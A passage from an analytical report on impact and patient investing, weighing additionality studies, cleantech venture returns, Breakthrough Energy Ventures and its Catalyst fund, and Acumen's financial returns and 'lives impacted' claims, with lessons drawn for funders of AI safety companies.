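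That assumption is too strict in some cases. A company might need $10 million when the only interested venture fund will put in $6 million, or a venture fund might join only because an impact investor has agreed to lead the round. It can also be too generous, since a round without traditional investors may have closed before they had a chance to invest. The 12 percent is also a share of investors, not of deals. By the paper's rule, the other 40 percent of rounds could include many that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

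The researchers also tested whether impact investors lead other investors to new kinds of deals. They checked whether traditional investors who had worked with an impact investor changed where they invested after the impact investor raised its next fund, and found no significant change. Rittenberg objects that this test measured only whether the traditional investors moved towards poorer and less densely populated places, when they might instead have become more patient or entered new industries. The objection is fair, although SSTI's members have an interest in the answer.

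Companies backed only by impact investors were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be sold, merge or list on a stock exchange than companies backed only by traditional investors, and the impact-backed companies that did so took 16 months longer. That would make sense if traditional investors had turned many of them down for sound financial reasons. Investors are more likely to earn a low return where their money is most likely to be decisive.

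Evaluations of individual funders rely more on judgement. The Global Innovation Fund, a charity that several governments and foundations set up in 2014, uses grants, loans and share purchases to support new ways of reducing poverty. By March 2019 it had committed $68.2 million to 25 grants and 14 other deals, which were loans, share purchases or a mix. The consultancy IPE Tripleline evaluated the fund that year by reviewing documents, interviewing staff and recipients, surveying the portfolio, comparing it with similar organisations, and visiting five projects.

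The evaluators concluded that many of the investments were "not additional in the strict sense", meaning that they would have happened without the fund. They credited the fund with helping in other ways, such as offering services that other funders did not and attracting further money. They advised the fund to be more selective and to say more clearly what it wanted to add, because many funders were pursuing the same high-impact deals. They also warned that taking bigger risks to be more additional might be incompatible with earning higher returns.

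The fund replied that it thinks of additionality more broadly. Even if a deal would have gone ahead anyway, the fund can improve the terms, speed up the company's growth or strengthen its commitment to poor customers. These are real ways to help, but almost any investor could claim them, and they justify a much smaller share of the credit. If the fund made a company grow 10 percent faster, only the value added by the faster growth should go in the formula, because the rest of the company's work would have happened anyway.

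Arabella Advisors, another consultancy, evaluated 18 program-related investments (PRIs) worth $23.9 million for the Rockefeller Foundation (2013). The recipients reported totals including 8,754 jobs created or maintained and 19,180 homes built or preserved. Most of Rockefeller's money had gone into funds with other investors, so the evaluators cautioned that these results might be only partly or indirectly due to the foundation. The evaluation relied on recipients' reports, interviews, a survey and site visits, and did not compare the recipients with similar organisations that Rockefeller had turned down. Half the recipients in the survey said the money had helped them achieve some social or environmental impact, but recipients who may want more money from the foundation are not impartial judges of whether they needed it.

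Some of the evaluation's details are better evidence about additionality than its totals. Three of the six growing organisations in the survey said Rockefeller's money cost them more than other investors' money. The price is therefore unlikely to have made the difference for those three, though the amount or timing might have. However, Rockefeller's guarantee allowed Centenary, a Ugandan bank, to lend to small farmers it could not otherwise have reached. Rockefeller's involvement with Juhudi Kilimo, a Kenyan lender, eventually led other investors to give the company more time.

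Many recipients valued the credibility that Rockefeller's name gave them, but one kept quiet about Rockefeller's investment because it feared other funders would wonder why such a large foundation had put in so little. Another worried that investors would ask why Rockefeller had not renewed its support.

The evaluation also shows that investing is expensive. In the twelve deals with cost figures, legal costs ranged from 1 to 20 percent of the amount invested. The formula should include these costs along with the return forgone. If legal costs were 5 percent, the foundation in the example would pay $250,000 to invest in the likely winner, which would use up more than two-thirds of the expected benefit.

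### Could a foundation's investments do as much good as its grants?

Foundations usually give away a small part of their assets each year and invest the rest. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A foundation’s investments could do as much good as its grants, potentially*, argues that foundations are neglecting most of their money. Suppose a foundation with $100 million makes $10 million in grants and invests $90 million. If each dollar invested does a tenth as much good as a dollar granted, the investments do as much good as $9 million in grants, almost doubling the foundation's impact.

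The argument relies on a few investments being far better than the rest. The author estimates that a good forestry fund avoids or absorbs at least 100 times as much carbon per dollar as a fund that refurbishes offices to save energy. Some places have enough land and skilled operators for more capital to produce more trees. Another example is a fund that backs small drug companies where capital is scarce and helps them through US approval. The author estimates that its health benefit per dollar is within a factor of ten of that of a charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That estimate depends on the fund speeding up approval by six months to a year and on other investors not stepping in. The author has not published the calculations and calls them light-touch.

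Even if the factor of ten is right, the comparison ignores timing, a problem the author acknowledges and a commenter presses. A foundation gives new grants every year, but an investment may stay in the same fund for ten years. A foundation that keeps $90 million in ten-year funds therefore makes only about $9 million of new investments a year. If a dollar invested does a tenth as much good as a dollar granted, that $9 million does as much good as $900,000 in grants. This is about 8 percent of the foundation's total impact, rather than nearly half.

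Another reply is that lower returns leave less money for future grants. Barber and colleagues found an average gap in returns of 4.7 percentage points before adjusting for risk. If the whole $90 million earned that much less, the foundation would lose about $4.2 million a year, more than two-fifths of its grant budget. The author believes that some investments do a lot of good without lowering returns but concedes that they are rare. A foundation would therefore have to put a large share of its money into a few funds, which is risky, or accept that most of its portfolio will do little good.

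The author's more modest claim, that a foundation can do some good through its investments without giving up returns, is much easier to defend. It is consistent with the exception Brest and colleagues make for investors who know something others don't. It also justifies spending some staff time looking for such investments, though less than the foundation spends on grants.

The essay found almost no institutional impact funds for AI safety and suggests that a foundation start one, perhaps to back companies that audit AI models. The fund's manager would have a commercial reason to raise more money from other investors. Such a fund could finance a lot of work that would not otherwise happen if good safety companies are struggling to raise money. If ordinary venture funds are already competing to invest in them, it would mostly buy shares that another investor would have bought anyway.

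## What has long-horizon venture capital achieved in climate technology?

Patient investors, who accept a longer wait and often a lower return than ordinary venture investors, have helped several climate companies get from an idea to a working plant or factory. There is much less evidence that they have earned a good return. The best-known test of this approach is Bill Gates's fund, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which began after ordinary venture funds had lost billions of dollars on clean technology.

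### The clean technology bust

Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016). High fuel prices and new subsidies had convinced investors that demand would grow quickly. Then natural gas became cheap, Chinese factories produced a glut of solar panels, and the financial crisis made it hard to raise money. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a network of charging stations, then went bankrupt. Kior, which turned plant waste into fuel, went public in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy three years later.

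Gaddy and colleagues wanted to find out which kinds of company had lost the money. They took start-ups that raised their first large round of venture funding in those years and estimated how much the investors in that round had got back by the end of 2014.

| Type of clean technology company | Returned per $1 invested |
|---|---|
| Software, including smart devices | about $3.50 |
| Financing and installing proven technology | $0.25 |
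| Other services, such as recycling | $0.20 |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

These figures are rough. Investors rarely disclose their stakes, so the researchers assumed that first-round investors owned 12 percent of each company when they sold. They also counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without raising money, going public or finding a buyer. This rule strongly affects the figures because about 90 percent of the start-ups in the data had neither closed nor given investors a way to sell.

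The sample was also small, with only ten clean technology deals from 2006, and a single company could change the results. Deals from 2010 earned 45 percent a year with Nest, a maker of smart thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion, and lost 23 percent a year without it. Tesla is missing from the sample because it raised its first round in 2004. By the paper's estimate, that $7.5 million round was worth $192 million on the day Tesla listed. The gain would have covered more than a third of the $500 million that investors lost on new combinations of hardware.

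Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why venture capital was a poor fit for energy hardware. New science took longer to perfect than the three to five years venture investors like to wait. Factories cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which companies often had to spend while still developing the technology. The products competed on price with cheap fuel and ordinary solar panels, so margins were thin. The utilities and industrial companies that might have bought the start-ups rarely wanted to.

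Drug development is also slow and expensive, but large drug companies often buy start-ups whose products regulators have not yet approved, which lets early investors sell their stakes. The paper suggests that this explains why medical start-ups did better. The difference it found is small, though, with about 6 percent of medical start-ups finding a buyer on good terms, compared with just under 4 percent in clean technology.

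Even when a company succeeds, a later sale can lower a venture fund's annual return. Hargadon argues in *Misguided Policy* that a fund's winners must return 10 to 20 times their cost to make up for its failures. An investment that returns ten times its cost earns 58 percent a year if the company is sold after five years, but 17 percent if the sale takes fifteen.

A later version of the study, Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017), also found that companies developing new hardware, materials or processes used the most capital and returned the least. The 2016 paper goes further and concludes that most companies failed for reasons unrelated to the wider economy, because some types did so much worse than others. That doesn't follow, since cheap Chinese panels would hurt a company developing a new solar cell far more than one selling energy software. The cause of failure matters for patient capital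 because a longer wait can save a company that needs more time, but not one whose product has become too expensive to sell.

### Returns since the bust

The investment adviser Cambridge Associates has dropped its benchmark for impact funds but still tracks clean technology. Its *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* covers 1,912 investments made by 797 funds from 2000 to 2024, with values up to the end of 2025. The figures are gross, so they don't deduct the fees and profit share that investors pay to fund managers.

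| Year of first investment | Early-stage IRR | Early-stage cash multiple | Early-stage multiple | Late-stage IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 5.8% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 47.5% |
| 2005–2009 | −3.2% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 8.6% |
| 2010–2014 | 8.9% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.5% |
| 2015–2019 | 11.0% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 17.1% |
| 2020–2024 | 19.5% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.3% |
| All years | 3.4% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.0% |

Over the whole period, early-stage deals earned 3.4 percent a year and paid back 70 cents in cash for each dollar invested. Late-stage deals earned 12.0 percent a year and paid back $1.20. Cambridge Associates compared gross and net returns at 371 funds of various types and found a median gap of about 3.2 percentage points. If the same gap applies here, early-stage investors have made almost nothing after fees.

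Early-stage deals from 2005 to 2009 did worst, and have lost about 30 percent of the money invested. That figure comes from Cambridge Associates, which used the funds' own accounts. Gaddy and colleagues reported a loss of "over half", but they had eleven fewer years of results, had to guess at many outcomes, and wrote off companies that might have recovered. Late-stage investors from the same years earned 8.6 percent, so the losses fell mainly on investors who funded unproven technology.

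Newer early-stage deals look much better, but investors have sold few of their shares. For each dollar they invested between 2020 and 2024, they have received 10 cents in cash and hold shares with an estimated value of about $1.50. The 19.5 percent return therefore depends almost entirely on estimates. Early-stage investors as a group will break even, before fees, only if their remaining shares sell for at least half of the funds' estimates.

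Returns also varied by product. Energy optimisation (efficiency, smart grids, storage, lighting and cleaner transport) earned 16.5 percent, while renewable power manufacturing (solar panels, wind turbines and biofuels) lost 7.0 percent a year. Software explains only part of that difference, because energy storage, which is mostly hardware, earned 28.9 percent. Price competition is probably another cause. One unit of solar power or fuel is much like any other, so a newcomer has to be cheaper than large, established producers from the start.

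Venture investors noticed the losses early. Global Venturing's *Venture capital troubles in clean energy* (2010) describes a paper by the Harvard academics Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda, who had already seen funds moving from energy production to efficiency, software, storage and transport. In the Cambridge Associates data, renewable power manufacturers that funds first backed in 2005–2009 received $5.5 billion, compared with $0.2 billion for those first backed in 2015–2019. A patient investor in the late 2010s faced little competition to fund such companies, so its money was more likely to be decisive.

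### A fund with a twenty-year horizon

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bill Gates and other rich investors pledged money for early-stage clean energy companies. Breakthrough Energy Ventures grew out of that effort and made its first investment in December 2017. The fund has an investment horizon of twenty years, twice the life of an ordinary venture fund, according to *Breakthrough Energy Ventures* (Cabot, 2023), a set of slides by one of its managing directors. Cabot lists Jeff Bezos, Michael Bloomberg, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz among the investors. More than half of the 32 staff had a PhD or had run a start-up, which should help them judge technologies that general venture funds find hard to assess.

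To qualify for investment, a company had to have the potential to cut greenhouse gas emissions by half a gigaton (500 million tonnes) a year, about 1 percent of the world's total. This threshold refers to what a company could achieve if its product succeeded on a huge scale. It isn't a forecast, since the fund has now backed more than 130 companies and about 100 cuts of that size would eliminate all the world's emissions.

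The test rules out small ideas, such as a company that could clean up one minor industrial process, however likely they are to succeed. Only a product with an enormous market can cut emissions enough to pass, so the test also leads the fund towards companies that could become very large, as any venture fund would want. One of Cabot's slides summarises this as "Returns = Impact". But the test does not cover additionality, so a company could pass easily even if five other investors were competing to fund it.

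### Fervo and Form Energy

Fervo Energy, which drills into hot rock to generate electricity around the clock, is Breakthrough Energy Ventures' most visible success. It raised about $916 million by selling shares privately between 2021 and 2025, according to *Fervo Energy Co*, a list of its US securities filings. Fervo Energy (2025) announced that the fund and other earlier backers had invested again in the last of these funding rounds. That round valued the company at $2.86 billion, according to Cleantech Group's *Fervo's IPO Establishes Enhanced Geothermal Baselines* (2026).

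In May 2026 Fervo went public at $27 a share and raised $2.2 billion (Fervo Energy, 2026). The shares closed at $36.54 on the first day, which valued the company at $10.4 billion (Energy Connects, *Geothermal Firm Fervo Soars 35% After $1.89 Billion IPO*, 2026). Fervo had also borrowed $421 million for its first commercial plant, in Utah. Fervo Energy (2026) announced that the plant's first 33-megawatt unit began commercial operation on 30 September, one day before its contractual deadline.

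Fervo's share price had already fallen to $14.33 by early October, when the short seller Morpheus Research (short sellers profit when a share price falls) claimed that the company was "unraveling". Morpheus alleged that Fervo's pilot site was cooling and that its Utah plant was losing water and had trouble getting power onto the grid. Heatmap's *Geothermal Insiders Unpack the Fervo Short* (2026) judged that the allegations raised real questions but that the truth was more complicated. Fervo had warned investors in August that it might have to cut output temporarily in 2027 because of problems at its transmission partners.

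By November the shares were at $9.03, valuing the company at about $2.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Fervo Energy Stock Rallies 16% Ahead of First Results* (2026). That figure includes 80.5 million new shares sold since the company was valued at $2.86 billion before the listing. The older shares alone were worth roughly $2.0 billion, about 30 percent less than eleven months earlier.

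The fund could still have made a large profit if it bought most of its shares years earlier at much lower prices. But it probably couldn't sell at the peak, because early investors usually have to hold their shares for about 180 days after a company lists, and 180 days after Fervo's first day of trading was 9 November. A fund manager who valued the holding in May would have reported a gain several times larger than one who valued it six months later.

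Fervo's climate benefit is also mostly in the future. It has contracts to supply 1,054 megawatts. If plants of that size ran continuously and replaced coal power, which emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would avoid about 9 million tonnes a year. That would be remarkable for a start-up, but it is less than 2 percent of the half-gigaton threshold, which Fervo would need about 57,000 megawatts to reach.

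Form Energy makes batteries that can supply power for several days. Breakthrough Energy's April 2026 newsletter, *Breaking Through*, reports that Form Energy has agreed to supply Crusoe with 12 gigawatt-hours of storage for AI data centres, enough to run a 100-megawatt data centre for five days. The agreement is a good sign that customers want the product, but the report comes from the company's own investor, and Form Energy still has to deliver the batteries at a profit. The agreement also doesn't show what the fund's shares would sell for.

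### What happened to the failures?

Far less is public about the fund's failures. Gates said in October 2025 that about 30 or 40 of its roughly 150 companies had failed, according to a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV, but the story doesn't name them. A failure rate of 20 to 27 percent would be low for early-stage venture capital, but many of the companies are young and still have money to spend. Companies still operating may also be worth far less than their investors paid.

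In 2023 Cabot wrote that 20 percent of investments usually "make the fund", but that Breakthrough Energy Ventures had so far "seen the inverse", presumably meaning that most of its companies were doing well. But the fund had been investing for little more than five years, and the losses on the 2006–2011 start-ups took several years to become clear.

A billionaire's backing and a decade of work may not be enough for a climate company to succeed. Modern Hydrogen, another company that Gates backed, captured carbon from natural gas and put it into asphalt. After about ten years, it laid off most of its employees. GeekWire's *Bill Gates-backed Modern Hydrogen lays off most of its employees* (2025) reports that on 30 October 2025 the company's finance chief told suppliers it was ending their contracts because of changes in its funding. Gates's support does not mean that Breakthrough Energy Ventures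 owned shares in the company, so its collapse can't count against the fund.

### Does the emissions test still apply?

In Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026* (2026), the fund's managing partner, Rodi Guidero, says that it backs companies "to deliver venture-scale returns" but gives no IRR, multiple or cash multiple. He reports that the companies have raised about ten dollars from others for every dollar the fund put in, which shows investors' interest but not profit. He does not estimate how much the companies have cut emissions.

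He does not mention the half-gigaton test either. He writes that the fund backs clean products that can beat existing ones on cost and performance without permanent subsidies. He adds that its focus areas "guide us, but they do not confine us". The April newsletter lists fully reusable rockets among the subjects that the fund's investors and founders discussed at a meeting in Houston.

The fund may still use the test. A letter to investors is partly an advertisement, and staff may estimate every company's potential emissions cuts in private. Requiring low costs can also help the climate, because few steelmakers or farmers will keep paying more for a cleaner product. But a cheap product does not necessarily cut emissions, so cost can't replace the original test.

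Outsiders have some reason to worry that the fund's incentives will make it drift towards profit. It began with about 20 investors and now has more than 75, including large institutions. Barber and colleagues' results suggest that many institutions won't accept lower returns for impact, so they may press the fund to favour profit when the two conflict. The fund could address this worry by publishing its emissions estimate for each new company. An AI safety funder that wants a similar rule to last should write it into the fund's contract and require the managers to report every year on whether they have followed it.

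### Why Catalyst stopped

A climate company with a working pilot still has to pay for its first full-size plant, which can cost more than venture funds will risk on one company. Infrastructure investors have enough money, but they want a long operating record, a reliable construction plan and customers on long contracts. The company can't build a commercial operating record until someone pays for that first plant.

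Breakthrough Energy, the parent organisation, set up a separate fund called Catalyst in 2021 to pay for these first plants. Catalyst used blended finance, which combines commercial money with public or philanthropic money on below-market terms. Latitude Media's *The project finance vacuum left by the Catalyst fund's demise* reports that the fund started with about $1.5 billion and aimed to mobilise $15 billion in all. It backed ten start-ups, including Heirloom, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and Rondo Energy, which makes batteries that store heat and switched on a large commercial project at a Californian oil company's site in October 2025.

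In February 2026 Catalyst stopped making new investments and laid off some staff, including its former leader, Mario Fernandez. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reported that Breakthrough Energy had no plans to raise a second fund of this kind. A spokesperson said that Catalyst had spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars" and would now look after the companies it had backed.

That does not explain the change. Catalyst apparently still had money, since the spokesperson declined to say what would happen to the remaining capital. Bloomberg's reporters pointed to the difficulty of earning a return on unproven plants while the US government was withdrawing support, and to the complexity of mixing philanthropic and profit-seeking money. The government had cancelled awards to several Catalyst companies, including Heirloom. Gates had also changed his priorities. Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era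 of Climate Giving Has Ended* reported that Breakthrough Energy had closed its policy and advocacy office in 2025, and Gates had argued that some climate finance would do more good in global health.

The decision does not mean that the ten projects failed, and most first plants take so long to build that it is too early to judge them. But the gap Catalyst was meant to fill, between venture capital and infrastructure finance, remains. On 18 February, Breakthrough Energy (2026) wrote in its newsletter that the "center of gravity is now infrastructure". Guidero's letter also describes the gap as one of the great investment opportunities of the time. Breakthrough Energy Ventures and several other venture firms are trying to raise $300 million for companies that need to scale up, a fifth of what Catalyst had.

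Lara Pierpoint, who directs philanthropic money to early climate companies at Prime Coalition, told Latitude Media that nothing had replaced Catalyst. Some of the donors she works with now hesitate to support new technologies because they can't see who would pay for the next stage.

### What a longer horizon did and did not fix

A longer horizon directly addresses only one of the four problems that Gaddy and colleagues identified, the time that new science takes. It lets a fund back a technology that may need fifteen years, and the fund doesn't have to sell when share prices are low, as Fervo's was in November 2026. But Fervo is weak evidence that funds need twenty years. It listed less than nine years after Breakthrough Energy Ventures made its first investment in any company, so an ordinary ten-year fund could have held the shares until the listing.

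Investors' patience does little to cover the cost of building plants. Fervo expected to spend about $1.2 billion in the year to March 2027, mostly on its Utah plant. That is about a third of the $3.5 billion that Breakthrough Energy Ventures had raised for all its companies by 2025. Fervo could pay because it had found lenders, stock-market investors and customers such as Google that would sign long contracts. Companies without such customers and financing will run out of money, however long their first investors are willing to wait.

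A longer wait also makes a good annual return harder to earn. To give investors 12 percent a year, a fund must return $3.11 per dollar after ten years but $9.65 after twenty. If the investors would accept 5 percent, the twenty-year fund would need to return only $2.65. A fund that promises venture-scale returns over a longer period therefore still needs enormously successful investments.

AI safety funders should therefore distinguish between offering more time and offering to accept a lower return. A team that needs five years to prove a new method of checking AI models may benefit from more time. A company with a useful product but only a dozen possible customers needs investors who will accept a lower return, because waiting will not make its shares worth ten times as much.

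## What did Acumen's investments in poverty-focused companies return?

Acumen expects to get back about 91 cents of every dollar it invested between 2001 and 2020 in companies serving poor people. Curran, Waldron and colleagues reported in *Investing as a Means* (2022) that it had collected only 32 cents of that in cash. The rest is an estimate of what Acumen's shares and loans will eventually bring in.

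Acumen raises donations and uses them to buy shares in companies or lend to them. When a company repays a loan or Acumen sells its shares, the money goes towards running costs and new investments, not back to donors. In 2014, for example, Acumen lent $750,000 for six years to the parent company of EthioChicken, which sells Ethiopian farmers chicks that survive better and lay more eggs. The parent company repaid the loan in full.

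### How much of the return is cash?

The 2022 figures cover 123 organisations outside the United States. The two lead authors worked for Acumen, and the valuations are Acumen's own.

| | All investments, 2001–2020 | Companies first backed by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Invested | $115m | $95m |
| Cash recovered | $36.8m | $35m |
| Estimated value of holdings | $68.6m | $49m |
| Cash multiple | 0.32 | 0.37 |
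| Multiple | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The older companies are better evidence because Acumen has had more time to sell its shares in them. Even for these companies, estimates make up more than half of the expected return. Acumen had reduced the cost of those holdings by $32 million for companies that failed or struggled, and added $16 million for shares it thought had risen in value. Without those unsold gains, the multiple falls from 0.88 to about 0.72.

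On its website, in *Patient Capital*, Acumen claims to have "received" 91 cents for every dollar invested. Its own report contradicts this.

Cash has come in slowly since then. Acumen (2024) reported $2 million returned in 2023. The cash flows in Acumen's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2026) imply about $3.6 million in 2024 and $2.1 million in 2025, counting share sales, loan repayments, interest and dividends. Over the same three years Acumen invested about $43 million. Some of the cash came from newer investments and from American companies. Even if all of it had come from the older portfolio, Acumen would need more than 25 years at that pace to collect the $68.6 million, though one large sale could shorten that considerably.

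Acumen also recorded $11.4 million of losses on its portfolio in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times what it earned in interest and dividends. Its accounts probably make the results look worse than they are, because Acumen normally values shares at what it paid, marks them down when a company gets into trouble, and rarely marks them up.

### What 91 cents costs a donor

Getting back 91 cents sounds like a loss of 9 cents, but the donor could have invested the dollar elsewhere in the meantime. At 7 percent a year, a dollar grows to $1.97 in ten years. If Acumen gets its 91 cents back after ten years, they are worth

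0.91 / 1.07¹⁰ = 0.46

in today's money. The investment has therefore cost about 54 cents.

| For each $1 | Value today of what comes back, at 7% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 32 cents after ten years | $0.16 | $0.84 |
| 91 cents after ten years | $0.46 | $0.54 |
| 91 cents after twenty years | $0.24 | $0.76 |

The twenty-year row is realistic. Acumen's founder, Jacqueline Novogratz, once thought patient capital meant waiting seven to ten years but now thinks it means ten to twenty, according to Real Leaders' *Money as Healing with Acumen’s Jacqueline Novogratz*.

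Based on the ten-year figures, investing a dollar is a better use of charitable money than granting it if the invested dollar does at least 54 percent as much good. An investment easily meets that threshold if the company would do the same things with it as with a grant.

But the 91 cents don't include Acumen's running costs. Curran and colleagues put these at about $70,000 a year for each company, while the average company received only about $935,000. Ten years of running costs have a present value of about $490,000, or 53 cents per dollar invested. Including them raises the cost of investing a dollar to about $1.07, slightly more than the $1 cost of a grant before the grantmaker's own expenses. Grantmakers also pay staff, though they rarely work with one recipient for a decade. Some of Acumen's spending pays for advice that may help the companies, and a donor might well want to fund that.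 But the running costs use up most or all of the saving from getting the money back.

In 2025 Acumen spent $25.0 million on managing its portfolio and put $12.1 million into companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $25.0 million includes grants and Acumen's accounts also cover subsidiaries that manage commercial funds. Still, small investments in difficult places take a lot of staff time.

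An AI safety funder might need a discount rate well above 7 percent. If it believes the next few years matter most, money returned in the late 2030s is worth much less to it than money it can spend now. At 20 percent a year, 91 cents returned in ten years is worth 15 cents today, so the investment costs almost as much as a grant, even before running costs.

### Why the winners did not pay for the losers

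Acumen's companies did not fail unusually often. *Failing Forward* (Waldron, Lim and Bhandari, 2023) sorted 120 of Acumen's investments by whether they had made progress against poverty and whether they had at least returned the money invested.

| | Returned the money | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Made progress against poverty | about 1/4 | about 3/8 |
| Did not | about 1/8 | about 1/4 |

About five-eighths therefore lost money. The report cites an estimate that 60 percent of venture-funded start-ups also lose money. Acumen made the table's yes-or-no judgments itself, and it could easily have been generous about what counted as some progress. The financial half of the table is less open to interpretation.

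Acumen's results differ from those of venture funds because it had none of the giant winners they rely on. No company came close to returning ten times its cost. The twenty most profitable companies are together expected to return 2.1 times their cost, and three-quarters of that return is in holdings Acumen has not yet sold.

Companies that serve poor customers earn thin margins, because these customers can't pay much and often live in remote areas that are expensive to reach. BioLite, an American company that makes solar home systems, earns twice the gross margin on sales through US shops as on sales of similar products to African distributors. Companies also end up doing work they never planned to do. Ten of the fifteen African companies in Acumen's portfolio offered customers loans or leases, though only two were formal lenders. Falling currencies, new regulations and fraud caused further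 losses. Acumen wrote off or wrote down at least $7.8 million on investments where it knew corruption or fraud had played a part.

Primary care clinics did especially badly. Acumen made nine such investments, and only one of the companies became financially sustainable. Another paid doctors $75 an hour but never averaged more than three visits a day at each clinic. Companies that charge governments or donors for serving poor people did much better, and Acumen expected them to return $1.33 per dollar invested. One of them, A to Z in Tanzania, made mosquito nets that UNICEF and other organisations bought.

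One patient investor can't make a company's other investors wait. Waldron and colleagues describe a company they call GrainCo, which grew, milled and sold its own grain and also bought from small farmers. It expanded before it had learned to run the business profitably, partly because other investors wanted it to grow quickly. Its second-hand harvesters were out of action most of the time, and it could not keep up with its debts. The larger investors eventually lost patience and pushed for a distressed sale.

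In a May 2026 letter, *Impact Capital at a Crossroads*, Novogratz wrote that the assumption that deep impact and high returns can coexist everywhere "has proven unrealistic, time and again". Only one of the more than 200 companies Acumen has supported has become a unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion). That company, Esusu, works on access to housing in the United States. The 2022 figures left out American companies, so Esusu may improve the return on Acumen's whole portfolio, but its success is little evidence of how companies that serve farmers earning $3 a day perform.

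Acumen's results support Novogratz's view, though it is also a convenient view for an organisation that depends on donations. Investing in poor countries doesn't by itself explain the low return, since the International Finance Corporation's investments there did about as well as US shares after typical fees. Acumen looks for companies that serve the poorest customers in those countries, which is a much harder way to make money.

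### Why loans brought in more cash than shares

Curran and colleagues traced $34 million of the cash that Acumen had recovered to either debt or shares.

| | Invested | Cash returned | Cash per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and convertible notes | $46.6m | $24.0m | $0.52 |
| Shares | $68.5m | $10.0m | $0.15 |

Borrowers have to repay Acumen on agreed dates, but Acumen has to find a buyer for its shares. It had bought shares in 85 companies but had sold some or all of them in only 16, and just six of those sales made a profit. ImpactAlpha's *Seven lessons from Acumen’s two decades of ‘patient capital’ investing* lists the six, which include the sale of its shares in M-KOPA and part of its stake in d.light, two companies that sell solar products. Acumen had invested $31 million in 30 agricultural businesses and had not sold any shares in them.

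The table leaves out the value of what Acumen still holds, so it doesn't prove that loans are more profitable. Convertible notes also don't fit neatly into either category, because they begin as loans and can turn into shares. But a funder that wants to reuse its money within a few years should take the difference seriously.

Acumen has since tried contracts that don't depend on finding a buyer. In 2021 it invested in Lizard Earth, a cocoa company in Sierra Leone with less than $100,000 in revenue. For the first five years, the company pays Acumen a small fixed percentage of the previous year's revenue. The payments stay low while the company is small, and Acumen gets some money back even if nobody buys the business. This arrangement could also suit an AI safety company that has steady income from a few customers but is unlikely to attract a buyer.

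### Did Acumen build the market for off-grid solar?

Acumen invested $30 million in 27 off-grid energy companies between 2007 and 2020 and regards this as its clearest success in building a market. In 2009, a survey of Kericho, a town in western Kenya, found only two solar products on sale. Battery torches made up 90 percent of the off-grid lighting devices. By 2014, Acumen had put more than $3 million into M-KOPA and d.light, which makes solar lanterns. A later study, cited by Curran and colleagues, counted 84 solar products in Kericho. Prices had fallen by 65 percent, sales had grown 32-fold, and shopkeepers had begun to call every solar product a "d.light".

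The market clearly grew, but it is much less clear how much of the growth Acumen caused. The figures include no comparison with a similar town that d.light and M-KOPA did not reach. Solar panels and LED lights were getting cheaper around the world, and other funders, including the Gates Foundation, backed M-KOPA. The case that Acumen made a difference is stronger for d.light, where it first invested in 2007, when the market barely existed, and again in seven later years.

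Some evidence suggests that the products help the people who buy them. An evaluation by d.light and the research organisation IDinsight found that solar home systems gave Ugandan households 2.9 more hours of light a day, according to Curran and colleagues. This does not show that the households became richer or that their children learned more.

Acumen also overstates how many people its companies connected to energy. It says they served 134 million people, equal to 31 percent of everyone who gained access to energy for the first time since 2010. But its customer surveys found that only 52 percent of its energy companies' customers were getting modern energy for the first time. Applying that share to the 134 million gives about 70 million people, or 16 percent of everyone who gained access.

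The sector has since lost money for other investors. The Access to Energy Fund, managed by the Dutch development bank FMO, lost €32 million in 2025, its fourth annual loss in a row. In *Highlights and other developments*, FMO blames a weaker dollar and poor results from solar home systems, mini-grids and clean cooking. The share of the fund's capital available to reinvest fell from 98.8 percent to 79.8 percent in one year, and FMO has become more selective about off-grid companies. Acumen made its $68.6 million estimate before most of these losses, which are a reason to doubt it, although they don't show what Acumen's own solar companies are worth.

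Novogratz partly blames nervous investors, who she says pulled out of solar, health care and cookstove companies just when change was possible. FMO says companies have struggled to grow and remain viable. Both explanations could be true, but a company that loses money on each customer won't be rescued by investors staying longer.

### Whose lives, and whose credit?

Acumen's preferred measure of success is the number of "lives impacted". Acumen reported 719 million by the end of 2024, and Novogratz put the figure at nearly 800 million in May 2026. These totals include lives impacted through the commercial funds Acumen sponsors as well as through its donated capital.

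Much of the count comes from sales of solar products. In its *2024 Annual Report*, Acumen admitted that its method could count more lives than a country has people, because customers replace worn-out products or own several at once. The method assumed that 3 percent of sales were repeat sales. In its *2025 Annual Report*, Acumen raised this to 21 percent for two companies in its clean energy fund, d.light and OPES. The fund now counts 79 of every 100 sales by these companies as new, down from 97, a cut of almost a fifth. Acumen deserves some credit for the correction, but its size shows how much the total depends on one assumption.

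Acumen also counts everyone a company reaches, however small its own investment was. The $115 million it had invested comes to 30 cents for each of the 380 million lives it claimed in 2022, but that leaves out the nearly $1 billion other investors had put in after Acumen. Customers and governments also paid for most of the products. EthioChicken had raised $18 million by 2018, compared with Acumen's loan of $750,000. Childhood stunting in the company's main region fell by 25 percent, and the Ethiopian government named EthioChicken as a major contributor. Even if the government is right, Acumen can claim credit only for the part of that improvement that its loan made possible.

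The count also gives a lantern the same weight as a large rise in income. Acumen's farm businesses served an average of only 3,800 farmers each in 2020, so they add little to the total, and a funder that chose investments by the number of lives would pick lanterns over them. Yet Curran and colleagues describe helping small farmers as some of Acumen's most transformative work, and cite a 35 percent rise in income for Colombian farmers who sold to a coffee mill that their collective owned.

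## What has the Gates Foundation gained by investing in drug and vaccine companies?

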